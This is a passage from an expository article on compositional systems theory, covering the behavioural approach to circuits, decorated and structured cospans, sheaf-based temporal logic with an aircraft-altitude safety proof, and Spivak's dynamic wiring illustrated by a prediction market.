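Dalrymple no longer believes in the original strategy, although he still thinks it is technically possible. It relied on every major developer agreeing to use AI this way, which he considers politically infeasible. He now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against dangerous ones. He also estimates that only 5 to 12% of economic output comes from tasks with specifications tight enough to have a single correct answer, which would have limited even the original plan.

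Ammann also has open questions, including how far the programme can rely on AI systems to do the proving and how to maintain the tools after 2027. She points to HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. She adds that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with system size, a problem she expects AI to ease.

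Category theorists disagree partly about whether to take part in the programme at all. Baez watched with "profoundly mixed emotions" and stayed out. Capucci defended it as "next-gen control theory" that could help balance electricity grids, and said that much of it combines existing methods. He accepted that others could misuse the results, but argued that this is true of any mathematics so abstract. Baez's work on joining systems supports that argument, since his team uses it for epidemic models and it also helped to inspire the double operadic theory.

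## An electrical circuit, where nothing is input or output

Each controller in the last example had an output that the other took as its input. A resistor has no fixed input or output. It has two ends, or terminals, each with a potential, measured in volts, and a current, measured in amps. Fixing the potentials at both terminals determines the current, and fixing the current determines the difference between the potentials.

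Jan Willems's behavioural approach suits systems like this. It describes a system by the set of trajectories that the system's laws permit, which Willems calls its behaviour. A trajectory gives the value of every variable at every time. *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) treats a model in this sense as an "exclusion law", which rules out some conceivable outcomes.

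Willems, in *Terminals and Ports*, gives two equations for a resistor of R ohms. Let V₁ and V₂ be the potentials and I₁ and I₂ the currents, counted as positive when they flow into the resistor. Then

V₁ − V₂ = R·I₁

I₁ + I₂ = 0

The first equation is Ohm's law, and the second means that no charge builds up inside. The system is the set of all histories of the four variables that satisfy both equations at every moment.

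### Which variables are inputs

In *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems*, Willems accepts that some systems have inputs and outputs but objects to starting from them. A physical law limits which values can occur together, but does not make one of them the cause of the others.

We can look for inputs after describing the circuit. *On a Canonical Distributed Controller in the Behavioral Framework* (2022) defines them for systems of linear differential equations. The inputs must be free, meaning that every choice of their histories is part of some permitted trajectory, and the outputs must contain no further free variables. The resistor's two potentials can serve as inputs, since they determine both currents. So can any pair of one potential and one current. The two currents cannot, because they must sum to zero, so five of the six possible pairs work. Zerz (2008) notes in *Behavioral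 Systems Theory* that a system generally allows several readings of cause and effect.

The modeller's choice of inputs is limited, because every valid choice for a given system has the same number of inputs, two for the resistor. A system's components can also rule out a choice. In Willems's example of a device with two pins, the forces on the pins must balance if the device contains only massless springs and dampers, so they cannot both be inputs, but they can be if it contains a mass.

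Some valid choices of input and output are also easier to simulate than others. A capacitor satisfies C·d(V₁ − V₂)/dt = I₁. With the current as input, the capacitor is an ordinary open system whose state is the stored charge. With the voltage as input, the output current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change, which the present state does not determine, so no Moore machine can model the capacitor this way.

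### Two resistors, joined two ways

When two systems share the variables at a terminal, one variable becomes equal on both sides and another sums to zero. Willems lists the same pattern for several kinds of terminal:

| Terminal | Equal on both sides | Sums to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | Potential | Current |
| Mechanical | Position | Force |
| Thermal | Temperature | Heat flow |
| Hydraulic | Pressure | Mass flow |

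Take a 2-ohm resistor with terminals 1 and 2 and a 3-ohm resistor with terminals 3 and 4. To put them in series, we join terminals 2 and 3. They now share one potential V, and the current that leaves the first resistor enters the second, so I₃ = I₁. From outside we see only V₁, V₄, I₁ and I₄. A history of these is permitted if there exists a V such that

V₁ − V = 2I₁

V − V₄ = 3I₁

Adding the equations gives V₁ − V₄ = 5I₁. Conversely, whenever this holds, V = V₁ − 2I₁ satisfies both equations. The pair therefore allows exactly the same end voltages and current as a single 5-ohm resistor.

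To put them in parallel, we join terminals 1 and 3 to an outside terminal a, and terminals 2 and 4 to an outside terminal b. Both resistors then have the same potential difference, so Vₐ − V_b = 2I₁ = 3I₃. The current entering at a is I₁ + I₃, which is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of that difference, so the pair acts as a 1.2-ohm resistor. With 6 volts across the ends, the series pair carries 1.2 amps and its middle is at 3.6 volts, while the parallel pair carries 3 + 2 = 5 amps.

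We can model the series pair with signals, but only by treating the two resistors differently. Suppose the 2-ohm resistor takes the current as input and outputs the middle potential, V = 6 − 2I, and the 3-ohm resistor takes that potential and outputs a current, I = V/3. A program that computes these in turn, starting from I = 0, gets currents of 2, 0.67, 1.56 and so on, which approach 1.2. If we swap the roles, so that V = 3I and I = (6 − V)/2, the currents are 3, −1.5, 5.25 and so on, which grow in magnitude without limit. Both programs describe the same circuit, and the circuit doesn't determine which way the arrows should point.

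Willems gives a mechanical version of the problem. If we treat forces as inputs and positions as outputs, then welding two pins together equates two outputs and ties two inputs to each other. Wiring an output to an input cannot represent this common kind of connection.

### Circuits as cospans

The calculation above joined equations, but we also want to compose the circuit diagrams themselves. A cospan from X to Y is an object N with two arrows into it, X → N ← Y. For a circuit, X and Y are finite sets of terminals, N is the set of nodes, and the arrows show where each terminal attaches. The 2-ohm resistor becomes {x} → {1, 2} ← {y}, and the 3-ohm resistor becomes {y} → {3, 4} ← {z}. We compose them by taking a pushout, which combines the two sets of nodes and merges the nodes attached to y, leaving {1, 2 = 3, 4}.

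Baez and Fong (2015), in *A Compositional Framework for Passive Linear Networks*, point out that a cospan has no preferred direction, since its mirror image is also a cospan. A cospan can also attach several terminals to one node. The cospan with one node, one terminal on the left and two on the right is a wire that branches. The parallel circuit is this branch, then the two resistors side by side, then the branch's mirror image.

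The set of nodes doesn't include the resistors, so Fong's *Decorated Cospans* (2015) adds them as a decoration. A functor F gives each set N a set F(N) of possible decorations, which here are graphs on the nodes N with a resistance on each edge. A map called the laxator combines a decoration on N with one on M into a decoration on their disjoint union. When nodes merge, F turns this into a decoration on the merged set. For the series pair, the result has a 2-ohm edge from 1 to 2 and a 3-ohm edge from 2 to 4. Fong proved that if F and its laxator obey certain laws, decorated cospans form a category with both end-to-end and side-by-side composition.

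### What a black box keeps

Baez and Fong call their functor from circuits to relations the black-box functor. To find a circuit's relation, they use the fact that a network of linear resistors settles into the potentials that waste the least power. For the series pair with ends at 6 and 0 volts and the middle at φ, the power is

(6 − φ)²/2 + φ²/3

The power is smallest at φ = 3.6, where it is 7.2 watts. For general end potentials the minimum is (V₁ − V₄)²/5, and half its derivative with respect to V₁ is (V₁ − V₄)/5, the current at terminal 1. So the minimum power, as a function of the terminal potentials, determines the whole relation between the terminal potentials and currents. This function depends only on the total resistance of 5 ohms, so resistors of 1 and 4 ohms would give the same function as resistors of 2 and 3 ohms.

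The composite of two of these relations holds when some shared potential and current satisfy both, as in the series calculation. Relations are needed because power functions cannot describe an ideal wire, whose zero resistance would make the power formula divide by zero. In the relation for an ideal wire, the potentials at its ends are equal, and the current that enters one end leaves the other. These wires are the category's identity arrows, so it must include them.

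The relations that arise are all Lagrangian, a condition from the geometry of classical mechanics. For a network of resistors whose terminal potentials can be chosen freely, this means that raising the potential at terminal a changes the current at b by the same amount as an equal rise at b changes the current at a. The theorem covers resistors, inductors and capacitors, but not batteries, diodes or transformers.

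The least-power rule is another way to state Ohm's law and the conservation of charge. It looks like a goal, and it follows from the equations without a modeller writing it in, but every network of resistors follows it. Minimising some quantity is therefore too weak a test for agency.

### A fault and two repairs

Fong's theorem is correct, but graphs don't meet its conditions, as Baez (2020) explained in the blog post *Open Systems*. In F(N), two graphs are the same only if their sets of edges are equal. If one engineer labels the 2-ohm resistor e and another labels it f, these are two different circuits in the theory, though no measurement could distinguish them.

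The laws on F also require that three decorations combine to the same result however we group them. Combining graphs combines their edge sets, and (E + E′) + E″ is not the same set as E + (E′ + E″), although their elements correspond one to one. A careful choice of sets can remove this difference, but E + E′ and E′ + E still differ, so swapping two side-by-side circuits breaks another law. Baez and his student Kenny Courser had noticed the problem with labels, and an anonymous referee of a different paper found the problem with grouping. Myers' early systems theory contained the same kind of error.

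Baez, Courser and Vasilakopoulou (2022), in *Structured Versus Decorated Cospans*, write that "many applications of decorated cospans were flawed" and revise the definition so that F(N) is a category instead of a set. Its objects are graphs on N, and its arrows include the relabellings of edges, so the laws need to hold only up to relabelling. The other repair, structured cospans, uses cospans of graphs. A functor L turns a set of terminals into a graph with those nodes and no edges, and an open graph is a cospan L(X) → G ← L(Y). Gluing two open graphs then combines their nodes and edges in one step, with no separate rule for decorations.

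Baez and colleagues prove that the two repairs give the same double category when, roughly, the systems on each N can be glued together in a way that respects changes of N. Structured cospans are simpler where both work. Open differential equations seem to need decorations, but *Double Categories of Open Systems* (Baez, 2025) reports that nobody has an airtight proof of this and that the exact conditions under which the two approaches agree are still unknown. The sums for the resistors are the same under either repair, because a circuit's relation does not depend on the names of its edges.

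### Steering a system that has no inputs

In *A categorical approach to open and interconnected dynamical systems*, Fong, Sobociński and Rapisarda (2015) extend the method to signals that change over time. Each signal has a value at every integer time, including negative times. A linear time-invariant system is a set of these signals that contains all sums, multiples and time shifts of its members and satisfies a technical condition called completeness. They divide each system's terminals into left and right groups so that systems can be composed, but warn against reading the groups as inputs and outputs.

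Each of these systems is the solution set of some equations A·u = B·w, where A and B are matrices whose entries can include s, a delay of one step. The matrices form a cospan. Different cospans can have the same solutions, for instance when one includes the extra equation 0 = 0. Removing such redundancy leaves what Fong and colleagues call a corelation, and they prove that corelations correspond one-to-one with these systems. Any equality between two systems can then be proved by rewriting diagrams.

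Their main application is controllability, which Willems defined without inputs. A system is controllable if, for any two permitted trajectories, a third one follows the first up to the present and joins the second after some finite delay. Consider two systems that share the signal v:

v(t) = u(t) + u(t − 1)

v(t) = w(t) + w(t − 1)

Each is controllable, since u is free in the first and w is free in the second, and a free signal can change course at any time. Joining them and hiding v gives

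u(t) + u(t − 1) = w(t) + w(t − 1)

The difference d = w − u satisfies d(t) = −d(t − 1), so it is negated at every step, past and future, and no signal at either end can change its size. With u held at 0, w could be 0 throughout or could alternate between 1 and −1, and no permitted trajectory leads from one behaviour to the other. Composing two controllable systems has produced an uncontrollable one, so controllability is not compositional.

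Fong and colleagues use this composite as their standard example, and they show what we need to know about two systems to tell that their composite is controllable. A system is controllable exactly when we can write it as a span, with arrows pointing out of the middle (u ← z → w), so that a free hidden signal z generates every trajectory. In the example, the largest controllable part is the plain wire, u = w. When two systems are both spans, their composite is controllable if the part where the spans meet is controllable. In earlier diagram algebras, every memory cell starts at 0, which forces d to be 0 and makes the example equal to a wire.

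This matters for an agent that must steer its surroundings. Even if the agent's equipment and the environment each respond fully when tested separately, the joined system could contain a quantity that the agent can never affect.

### No run, or too many

A relation does not have to give a next state. One of the two loops of Mealy machines described earlier had no consistent pair of outputs, and the other had two. Joining relations gives an empty set for the first loop and a set of two elements for the second.

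Circuit equations can likewise have no solution or infinitely many. If we require 6 volts across an ideal wire, no current satisfies the equations. If two ideal wires connect the same pair of nodes, the total current is fixed but its division between them is not, so there are infinitely many solutions. Connecting ideal batteries of 5 and 6 volts in parallel also gives equations with no solution. In a linear theory, the all-zero trajectory is always a solution, so a composite always has at least one trajectory, but it may have no others. By contrast, Moore machines joined by a lens always have exactly one next state for each state and input.

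*Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) explains this contrast using bond graphs, engineering diagrams in which every connection carries an effort and a flow, such as a voltage and a current, whose product is power. Bond graphs don't specify a direction of cause, and they "need not admit an evolution at all". In Spivak's own language, every expression denotes a deterministic machine that moves in steps. In exchange, the language can't express a rigid constraint, so to weld two pins, a modeller has to use a stiff potential, which works like a very strong spring.

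The guaranteed next state may be a poor one. Suppose a spring of stiffness k turns a gap d between the pins into (1 − k)d at each step. For k = 0.9, a tenth of the gap remains after one step. For k = 3, the gap doubles and changes sign every time. The relation d = 0 leaves no gap, as long as the rest of the system can satisfy it. The constraint on the batteries can be softened in a similar way. If each has an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms, the 1-volt mismatch drives 5 amps around the loop, and the circuit has a single solution again.

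### Acting and sensing as readings of a relation

A voltmeter is a resistor as well as a sensor. If we attach one across the 3-ohm resistor in the series circuit, it draws some current and lowers the potential it measures. The potential without the meter is 3.6 volts, but a 6-ohm meter reads 3.0 and a 1,000-ohm meter reads 3.596. In general, a meter of resistance m reads 3.6·m/(m + 1.2). The influence runs both ways for any finite m, but the meter's effect on the circuit is negligible when m is large. A battery, by contrast, acts on a circuit by setting a voltage, to the extent that its internal resistance is small.

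This agrees with Baez's remark that one-way influence is at best an approximation in nature, where a system that affects another is generally affected in return. It also qualifies Willems' argument, because the equations allow several choices of input but the sizes of the resistances make only one of them a good approximation. An arrow from environment to agent can therefore represent a physical fact, as long as the modeller checks how much the agent affects the environment.

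Willems treats control as a form of interconnection. A controller is a system that shares variables with the system it controls, and it works by ruling out some of that system's trajectories. For example, a door closer made of a spring and a damper reliably shuts the door, but we can't divide it into a part that senses the door's position and a part that pushes. The one pin it shares with the door has a position and a force, and we add the description of the position as an observation and the force as an action.

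On this view, an agent is a system that restricts what can happen around it, and its boundary is whichever set of shared variables we choose to separate it from its environment. The four-function picture of agent and environment then holds only where the influence in each channel is close to one-way. Lenses fit the writer and the reviewer well because engineers design digital hardware to keep influence close to one-way, and reading a stored draft doesn't change it. They fit a robot's hand less well, because the hand can feel a cup only by pressing on it.

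## Aircraft that must keep apart, specified with sheaves

Keeping aircraft apart involves several systems that handle time differently. A plane's altitude changes continuously, its collision-avoidance unit sends messages at separate moments, and its pilot reacts after a delay. A project with NASA and Honeywell needed one mathematical description for all of them, which led Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou (2016) to the approach in *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves*. They describe each part by the ways it can behave over every interval of time.

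Willems also described systems by their runs, but his runs last forever, and nobody can observe such a run. *Temporal Type Theory* (Schultz and Spivak, 2017), which turns the approach into a logic, gives an example of a system with no such runs. Every solution of dx/dt = 1 + x² has the form tan(t + c), which lasts for only π seconds before it becomes infinite, so the system has no run over all of time, though it has many over any three-second window.

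### Runs that glue and rules that don't

A sheaf on time assigns a set of possible runs to each window of time, and it satisfies two conditions:

- A run on a window restricts to a run on every smaller window inside it.
- If runs on two overlapping windows agree on the overlap, exactly one run on the combined window restricts to both.

Suppose that in one run, covering seconds 0 to 4, a plane climbs at a steady rate from 0 to 100 feet. In another run, covering seconds 2 to 6, the plane climbs at the same rate from 50 to 100 feet and then flies level. The two runs agree from second 2 to second 4, so they glue into a single six-second run. If the second run had started at 60 feet, they would not glue.

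Some rules can hold for two runs but fail for the run made by gluing them together. Suppose a climb signal may stay on for at most one second at a time. A run with the signal on from 0 to 0.8 seconds obeys this rule, and so does one with it on from 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The two runs agree on their overlap, but the combined run keeps the signal on for 1.3 seconds. An overlap longer than one second would prevent this, because a signal that stayed on throughout the overlap would already break the rule. For other rules, no overlap is long enough. If a plane's altitude may vary by at most 5 feet in total, the plane can rise 3 feet before the overlap and 3 feet after it. Each run then obeys the rule, but the combined run breaks it.

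A contract specifies which runs are acceptable. Schultz and colleagues therefore require a contract to satisfy only the restriction condition. Schultz and Spivak instead change the timeline, so that its points are closed intervals as well as single instants. A window contains all the closed intervals inside it. The windows from 0 to 0.8 and from 0.5 to 1.3 no longer cover the window from 0 to 1.3, because the interval from 0.1 to 1.2 lies in neither. The gluing condition then does not apply to the combined run, so rules about duration can be sheaves too. Schultz and Spivak also make the possible runs depend only on a window's length, not its date, which allows comparisons between different times.

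In the resulting logic, the truth value of a statement is the collection of windows on which it holds. A statement that holds on a window must hold on every smaller one, so "a warning leads to a climb within ten seconds" counts as true on any window too short to contain a violation. *Temporal Landscapes*, a 2019 paper on a graphical logic, explains these truth values with pictures. With such truth values, "P or not P" can fail. For example, on a window in which a plane climbs through 1,000 feet, neither "the plane is above 1,000 feet" nor its negation holds.

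### Machines that keep different kinds of time

In this approach, a machine is a sheaf of runs with two maps, one giving each run's input signal and the other its output signal. Machines join by sharing the signals on their common wires, so Libkind and Myers class it as a version of Willems' approach.

The runs of a discrete machine are paths through a graph, with one edge for each tick of a clock. To connect it to a continuous machine, we have to define what it does in a window of 1.5 ticks. Schultz and colleagues record the window's phase, which is how far into a tick it starts, and use the shortest path that covers the window. A window of 1.5 ticks needs two edges if it starts at phase 0.2 and three if it starts at 0.7. Two runs glue only if their phases match, so the ticks stay evenly spaced. For hybrid systems, which mix smooth change with sudden jumps, Schultz and Spivak start with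 a sheaf of continuous runs and add a set of allowed jumps, which can happen at any moment.

A machine is total if, from every state and for every way its input can continue, its run can continue in at least one way. It is deterministic if the run can continue in at most one way. Moore machines are both, but differential equations need not be. Starting from 1, the solution of dy/dt = y² becomes infinite after one second, so that system is not total. Starting from 0, a solution of dy/dt = 2√|y| can stay at 0 for any length of time and then grow quadratically, so that system is not deterministic.

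Wiring can also destroy these properties, as in the loops of Mealy machines that had no consistent outputs or more than one. Schultz and colleagues avoid this by requiring machines to be inertial, meaning that a run up to the present fixes the output for at least the next ε seconds, for some positive ε. They prove that total inertial machines stay total and inertial under every wiring diagram, and that deterministic inertial machines stay deterministic and inertial. This holds for the same reason as it did for Moore machines in a loop, with ε seconds in place of one step.

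A plane is not inertial, because its altitude half a second from now depends on the controls in the meantime. A pilot who always takes five seconds to act is inertial, and so are the pilot and plane together. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system can be total and deterministic even if some of its parts are not inertial.

*Abstraction, Composition and Contracts* (Speranzon, Spivak and Varadarajan, 2018) uses sheaves to model a simplified collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. Each plane carries a unit with three states: level flight, climb and descend. At regular intervals the unit receives the altitude and current manoeuvre of both planes, which determine its next state. In the model, the pilot immediately follows the unit's advice by setting the elevator, the control surface that tilts the plane up or down, to one of three angles. A linear differential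 equation with four variables gives the plane's altitude. A run of the combined system consists of a run of the unit and a run of the plane that agree on the elevator angle.

Speranzon and colleagues accept that an ordinary hybrid model could describe this example. They argue that with sheaves, the designer doesn't have to choose the whole system's discrete and continuous states in advance. This would matter more in a larger system, but they write that they lacked the tools to attempt one.

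### Four contracts for one plane

Schultz and Spivak prove a safety property for a simpler case, in which a single plane must reach a safe altitude above the ground and stay there. The collision-avoidance unit is a version of TCAS, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System that airliners carry. The model has four positive numbers: the safe altitude, a margin, the pilot's delay and the plane's rate of climb. Let a be the altitude, T the command from TCAS and P the command that the pilot passes to the plane. Each command is either "climb" or "level". The contracts are:

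- **Altitude:** a ≥ 0, and the margin is positive.
- **TCAS:** T is "climb" when a < safe + margin and "level" when a > safe + margin.
- **Pilot:** P repeats T after exactly the delay.
- **Plane:** da/dt equals the rate when P is "climb" and 0 when P is "level".

Unlike the certificates for the two controllers, these contracts do not separate assumptions about inputs from guarantees about outputs. The whole system satisfies an outer contract if the inner contracts together imply it. Here the outer contract is that on any window that includes time 0,

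a ≥ safe whenever t > M, where M = delay + safe/rate

The derivation has six steps. Let N = safe/rate, the time the plane needs to climb from the ground to the safe altitude.

1. The altitude never decreases, because its rate of change is never negative.
2. At time N, either a > safe or a < safe + margin.
3. If a > safe at time N, step 1 keeps it there.
4. If a < safe + margin at time N, then by step 1 the same was true at every moment since time 0, so TCAS commanded a climb from time 0 to time N.
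5. The pilot passed on that command from time "delay" to time M. The plane climbed for N seconds and gained N × rate = safe feet.
6. The climb started at 0 feet or higher, so a ≥ safe at time M, and step 1 keeps it there.

The proof needs the margin in step 2 because the logic of temporal type theory doesn't let us split the cases into a ≥ safe and a < safe, as ordinary logic would. It does allow two cases that overlap, and the margin provides the overlap. This suits a physical system, since no altimeter can measure precisely enough to tell whether a plane is at exactly 1,000 feet.

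For example, with a safe altitude of 1,000 feet, a margin of 100 feet, a delay of 5 seconds and a climb rate of 25 feet per second, N is 40 seconds and M is 45. The table shows a plane that starts on the ground, with the commands that apply from each moment on.

| Time (seconds) | Altitude (feet) | TCAS | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | climb | level |
| 5 | 0 | climb | climb |
| 45 | 1,000 | climb | climb |
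| 49 | 1,100 | level | climb |
| 54 | 1,225 | level | level |

The plane reaches the safe altitude after exactly 45 seconds, so no smaller value of M would work for these numbers. It also rises 125 feet past the height at which TCAS commands level flight, and no contract limits this overshoot. The run is a useful check that the contracts are consistent, since contradictory contracts would imply any outer contract.

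### What the proof takes as given

Schultz and Spivak prove that the four contracts imply the outer one. Showing that a real unit, pilot or plane satisfies its contract takes testing or another proof. The pilot's contract is probably the hardest to establish. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their TCAS's advisory to climb, and collided with a plane that was descending on its own TCAS's advisory.

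The outer contract is also weaker than what air traffic needs. Aircraft must stay apart at all times, but this contract allows the plane to be too low for the first M seconds. After that, safety depends on step 1, which holds only because the model has no command to descend. With such a command, a plane that was high enough at time N could be too low a minute later. Schultz and Spivak suggest reducing two planes to their single plane by taking the difference between the two altitudes. But either plane can change that difference, and the contracts describe only one pilot. The model also has no wind and no air traffic controller, and a modeller chose the safe altitude.

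### Later use and competing tools

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) uses the logic to describe fault detection in self-driving cars. The modules that process data from cameras, GPS and other sensors test one another's outputs, and the pattern of failed tests helps to identify the faulty modules. In one example, three modules that report 100 times a second can always identify a single fault among themselves at any instant. When the tests also compare results across three successive instants, they can identify up to three faults among the nine module outputs. The paper derives these numbers from graph theory and uses the logic to state how they grow with the number of instants compared.

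*A Compositional Sheaf-Theoretic Framework for Event-Based Systems* (2020) applies interval sheaves to systems that respond to events and relies on the theorem about total, deterministic and inertial machines.

Nobody appears to have published software for temporal type theory. Schultz and Spivak note that proof assistants such as Coq and Lean could check proofs in it, but they wrote the airspace proof by hand. *Sheaves as a Means to Maintaining Consistency in Model-based Systems Engineering* (Gibson, 2026) includes proofs checked in Lean, but its sheaves concern whether the electrical, thermal, mechanical and software views of one design agree, not time.

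Engineers already have other logics for behaviour over time. Several of them have model checkers, which are programs that take a model and a formula and automatically search for a proof or a counterexample. But Schultz and Spivak call their own logic "wildly undecidable", meaning that no program could settle every question it can express. They offer it instead as a "big tent" that can hold statements from many logics, so that a proof found by a model checker could become one step in a longer argument.

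Schultz and Spivak show how this works for two established logics. Linear temporal logic has an operator "P until Q", which becomes the statement that Q holds at some later time and P holds at every moment before it. To match the usual version, each basic statement must be either true or false at each moment, and "there is a later time" must become "it is not the case that there is no later time". Metric temporal logic adds time limits such as "within five minutes", which only require adding numbers to times. They believe other temporal logics fit too but do not prove it.

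Signal temporal logic, which deals with continuous signals such as altitude, has had more practical development. The program STLmc checks its formulas for hybrid systems, and *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes a version in which verification is decidable. The one-plane example is small enough for hybrid methods to handle too, so it does not show that a common language saves any work.

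Hybrid-system verification has also gone further with the aircraft problem. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used a theorem prover to determine when advice from ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, is safe for two aircraft. They found cases where the real system's advice conflicted with their theorem.

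## A prediction market that rewires itself

In almost every case so far, the wiring stays the same while the system runs. The pilot always listens to the collision-avoidance unit, and the reviewer always reads the writer's drafts. But many real connections change. A closed eyelid cuts the retina off from the light, and a company can change its supplier. Spivak uses the term mode dependence for cases where the connections between systems depend on the systems' own states.

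### Connections that depend on the state

In *Nesting of dynamical systems and mode-dependent networks*, Spivak and Tan (2015) gave each box a set of modes. The mode determines which input and output ports the box has, and an "event map" assigns a wiring diagram to each combination of modes. At each step the boxes exchange signals through the current diagram and update their states. This may change their modes, and therefore the diagram for the next step.

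The paper's running example starts with a nerve cell in the retina that is resting, firing or recovering. Its state also includes a number a that measures its adaptation to light. A resting cell that receives light of strength x fires if x − a is at least α, and a then rises by x/β. Otherwise it keeps resting and a is divided by β. After firing, the cell recovers for one step and then rests again, and a is divided by β at each of these two transitions. Only a resting cell has a port for light, although the paper's list of ports contradicts its update rule by giving the port to the other two modes instead. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, light of strength 0.8 makes the cell fire every third step, which is as often as the modes allow. Light of strength 0.55 makes it fire only every fourth step, because a is still slightly too high when the cell first returns to rest.

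Spivak and Tan use two diagrams to let the eye blink, one with wires from the light to the nerve cells and one without. A separate box, representing a region of the brainstem, switches to the second diagram when the average signal from the cells is too high. The blink rule could have gone inside the eye's own update, but then changing the reflex would mean rewriting the eye instead of only changing the wires. Spivak and Tan prove that these networks nest, as fixed wiring diagrams do, and remark that many plausible definitions would not allow this.

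Spivak later called this presentation "fairly ad hoc". His 2020 paper needs no event map, because an ordinary map between polynomials can already contain several wirings. Suppose a company buys widgets from one of two suppliers, and W is the set of possible widgets. The company's interface is 2y^W, since its output is a choice of supplier and its input is a widget. Each supplier's interface is Wy. The map that joins them into a closed system has the backward part

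(k, w₁, w₂) ↦ wₖ

so the company receives the widget of whichever supplier k it has chosen. Cutting a wire takes a little more care. In another of his examples, a person assembles a machine by connecting one unit to another, and the second unit needs a default input to use until the connection exists.

The rule that turns the company's choice into a connection never changes. If the company should trust a supplier less after each late delivery, it can keep a record in its own state. But in some groups the record belongs to no single member. In a prediction market, for example, the weight given to each trader's forecast changes with every result. We can model this by giving the wiring a state of its own.

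### A machine whose outputs are wirings

Any two polynomials p and q have an internal hom, written [p, q], which is also a polynomial. Its positions are the maps from p to q, so each position is a wiring. A direction at the wiring φ is a pair (i, e), where i is an output of p and e is an input that q accepts at φ(i). This pair determines everything that flows through the wiring in one step, since φ turns i into an output of q and e into an input for p. A machine with interface [p, q] therefore outputs a wiring, receives what flows through it, and then selects the next wiring. A fixed wiring is such a machine with only one state.

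For the thermostat and its room, p is 6y⁶ and q is y. There are 46,656 wirings, and the flow at each step is one of six combinations of heater output and room reading, so [p, q] is 46,656y⁶. A machine with this interface can repair the crossed wire that made the temperature fall without limit. It has two states, crossed and straight, and starts in crossed. When it observes the heater off and the room cold, it switches to straight and stays there.

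| Step | Wiring | Heater | Temperature | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | crossed | on | 18 | cold |
| 1 | crossed | off | 19 | ok |
| 2 | crossed | off | 18 | cold |
| 3 | straight | off | 17 | cold |
| 4 | straight | on | 16 | cold |
| 5 | straight | on | 17 | cold |
| 6 | straight | on | 18 | cold |

From step 6 on, the pair follows its usual 12-step cycle. Neither the thermostat nor the room has changed.

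A machine with states S and interface [p, q] can be composed with one that has states T and interface [q, r]. The composite has states S × T, and its wiring in each state is the first machine's wiring followed by the second's. Each part updates on what flowed through its own section. With polynomials as objects and these machines as arrows, we get a bicategory called Org, short for dynamic organisations. This means that there are also maps between arrows, and that regrouping a chain of arrows only relabels the states of the result. By June 2026 Spivak had renamed it ℙC, for polynomial coalgebras.

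Shapiro and Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, used Org to add state to the structures that describe composition. In a dynamic operad, the operations from a list of boxes to a larger box are the states of a machine. Each operation acts as a wiring, and whatever flows through it determines which operation comes next. If every box has the same interface p, a dynamic operad consists of:

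- for each number n, a machine with interface [p ⊗ … ⊗ p, p], where p appears n times before the comma;
- a rule that merges nested states into a single state.

The rule must respect both the wirings and the updates. Merging and then updating must give the same state as updating each level and then merging.

### Two traders and a price

Shapiro and Spivak's first example is a prediction market. A forecast gives each possible outcome a probability above zero. A trader outputs a forecast and receives the outcome, so its interface is Δy^X, where X is the set of outcomes and Δ is the set of forecasts. The market has the same interface.

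The state of the market is a list of positive weights μᵢ, one for each trader, that add up to 1. The market's forecast, which serves as its price, is the weighted average of the traders' forecasts. When the outcome x arrives, the wiring passes it to every trader and the weights become

μᵢ′ = μᵢ·γᵢ(x) / P(x)

where γᵢ(x) is the probability that trader i gave to x, and P(x) is the probability that the market gave to it. Traders who gave x more probability than the market did gain weight, and the others lose it.

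Suppose Ann and Bob have equal weights and forecast 0.8 and 0.4 for some event, so the price is 0.6. If the event happens, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.4/0.6 = 1/3. The price for the next event then depends on who makes which forecast. If they make the same forecasts as before, it is 0.667, and if they swap forecasts, it is 0.533.

The weights can also represent wealth. Shapiro and Spivak partly took the example from Kelly betting, a way of staking money that maximises its long-run growth. Ann starts with 0.5. She spends 80% of it, or 0.40, on contracts that pay 1 if the event happens, and the other 0.10 on contracts that pay 1 if it doesn't. Bob spends 0.20 on the first kind and 0.30 on the second. One contract of each kind is available, so the prices are the total amounts spent, 0.60 and 0.40. Ann's 0.40 buys two thirds of the first contract and Bob's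 0.20 buys one third. If the event happens, their payouts are the new weights.

In the next table they make the same forecasts in every round.

| Round | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Price | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.600 | yes |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 | yes |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.720 | no |
| 4 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0.629 | |

The market updates the traders' weights by Bayes' rule, with the traders as rival hypotheses. Its probability for the first three results is 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.28 = 0.112, which is the average of Ann's, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and Bob's, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. If two traders start with equal weights, the market's probability is the average of theirs for any forecasts and any sequence of results, so the market gives the actual results at least half the probability that the better trader gave them.

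The market changes the strength of its connections but never cuts one. If the event happens ten times in a row, Bob's weight falls to 1/1025, but it can't reach 0. He then overtakes Ann after only seven rounds without the event. Shapiro and Spivak rule out forecasts of zero partly because a trader who gave the actual outcome no probability would lose all weight permanently.

The interface shows traders the outcome but not the price or one another's forecasts, so they can't trade on what others seem to know. The model also doesn't include a reason for Ann's forecast. The closest thing to a goal is the update rule, which rewards accuracy because Shapiro and Spivak chose a rule that does.

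### Markets inside markets

A market has the same interface as a trader, so it can trade in a larger market. Suppose Ann and Bob's market has weight 1/2 in an outer market, and a third trader, Cat, has the other 1/2 and forecasts 0.3. The inner price is 0.6, so the outer price is 0.45. If the event happens, the inner market's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.6/0.45 = 2/3 and Cat's becomes 1/3. Ann and Bob split the inner market's share 2 to 1, as before.

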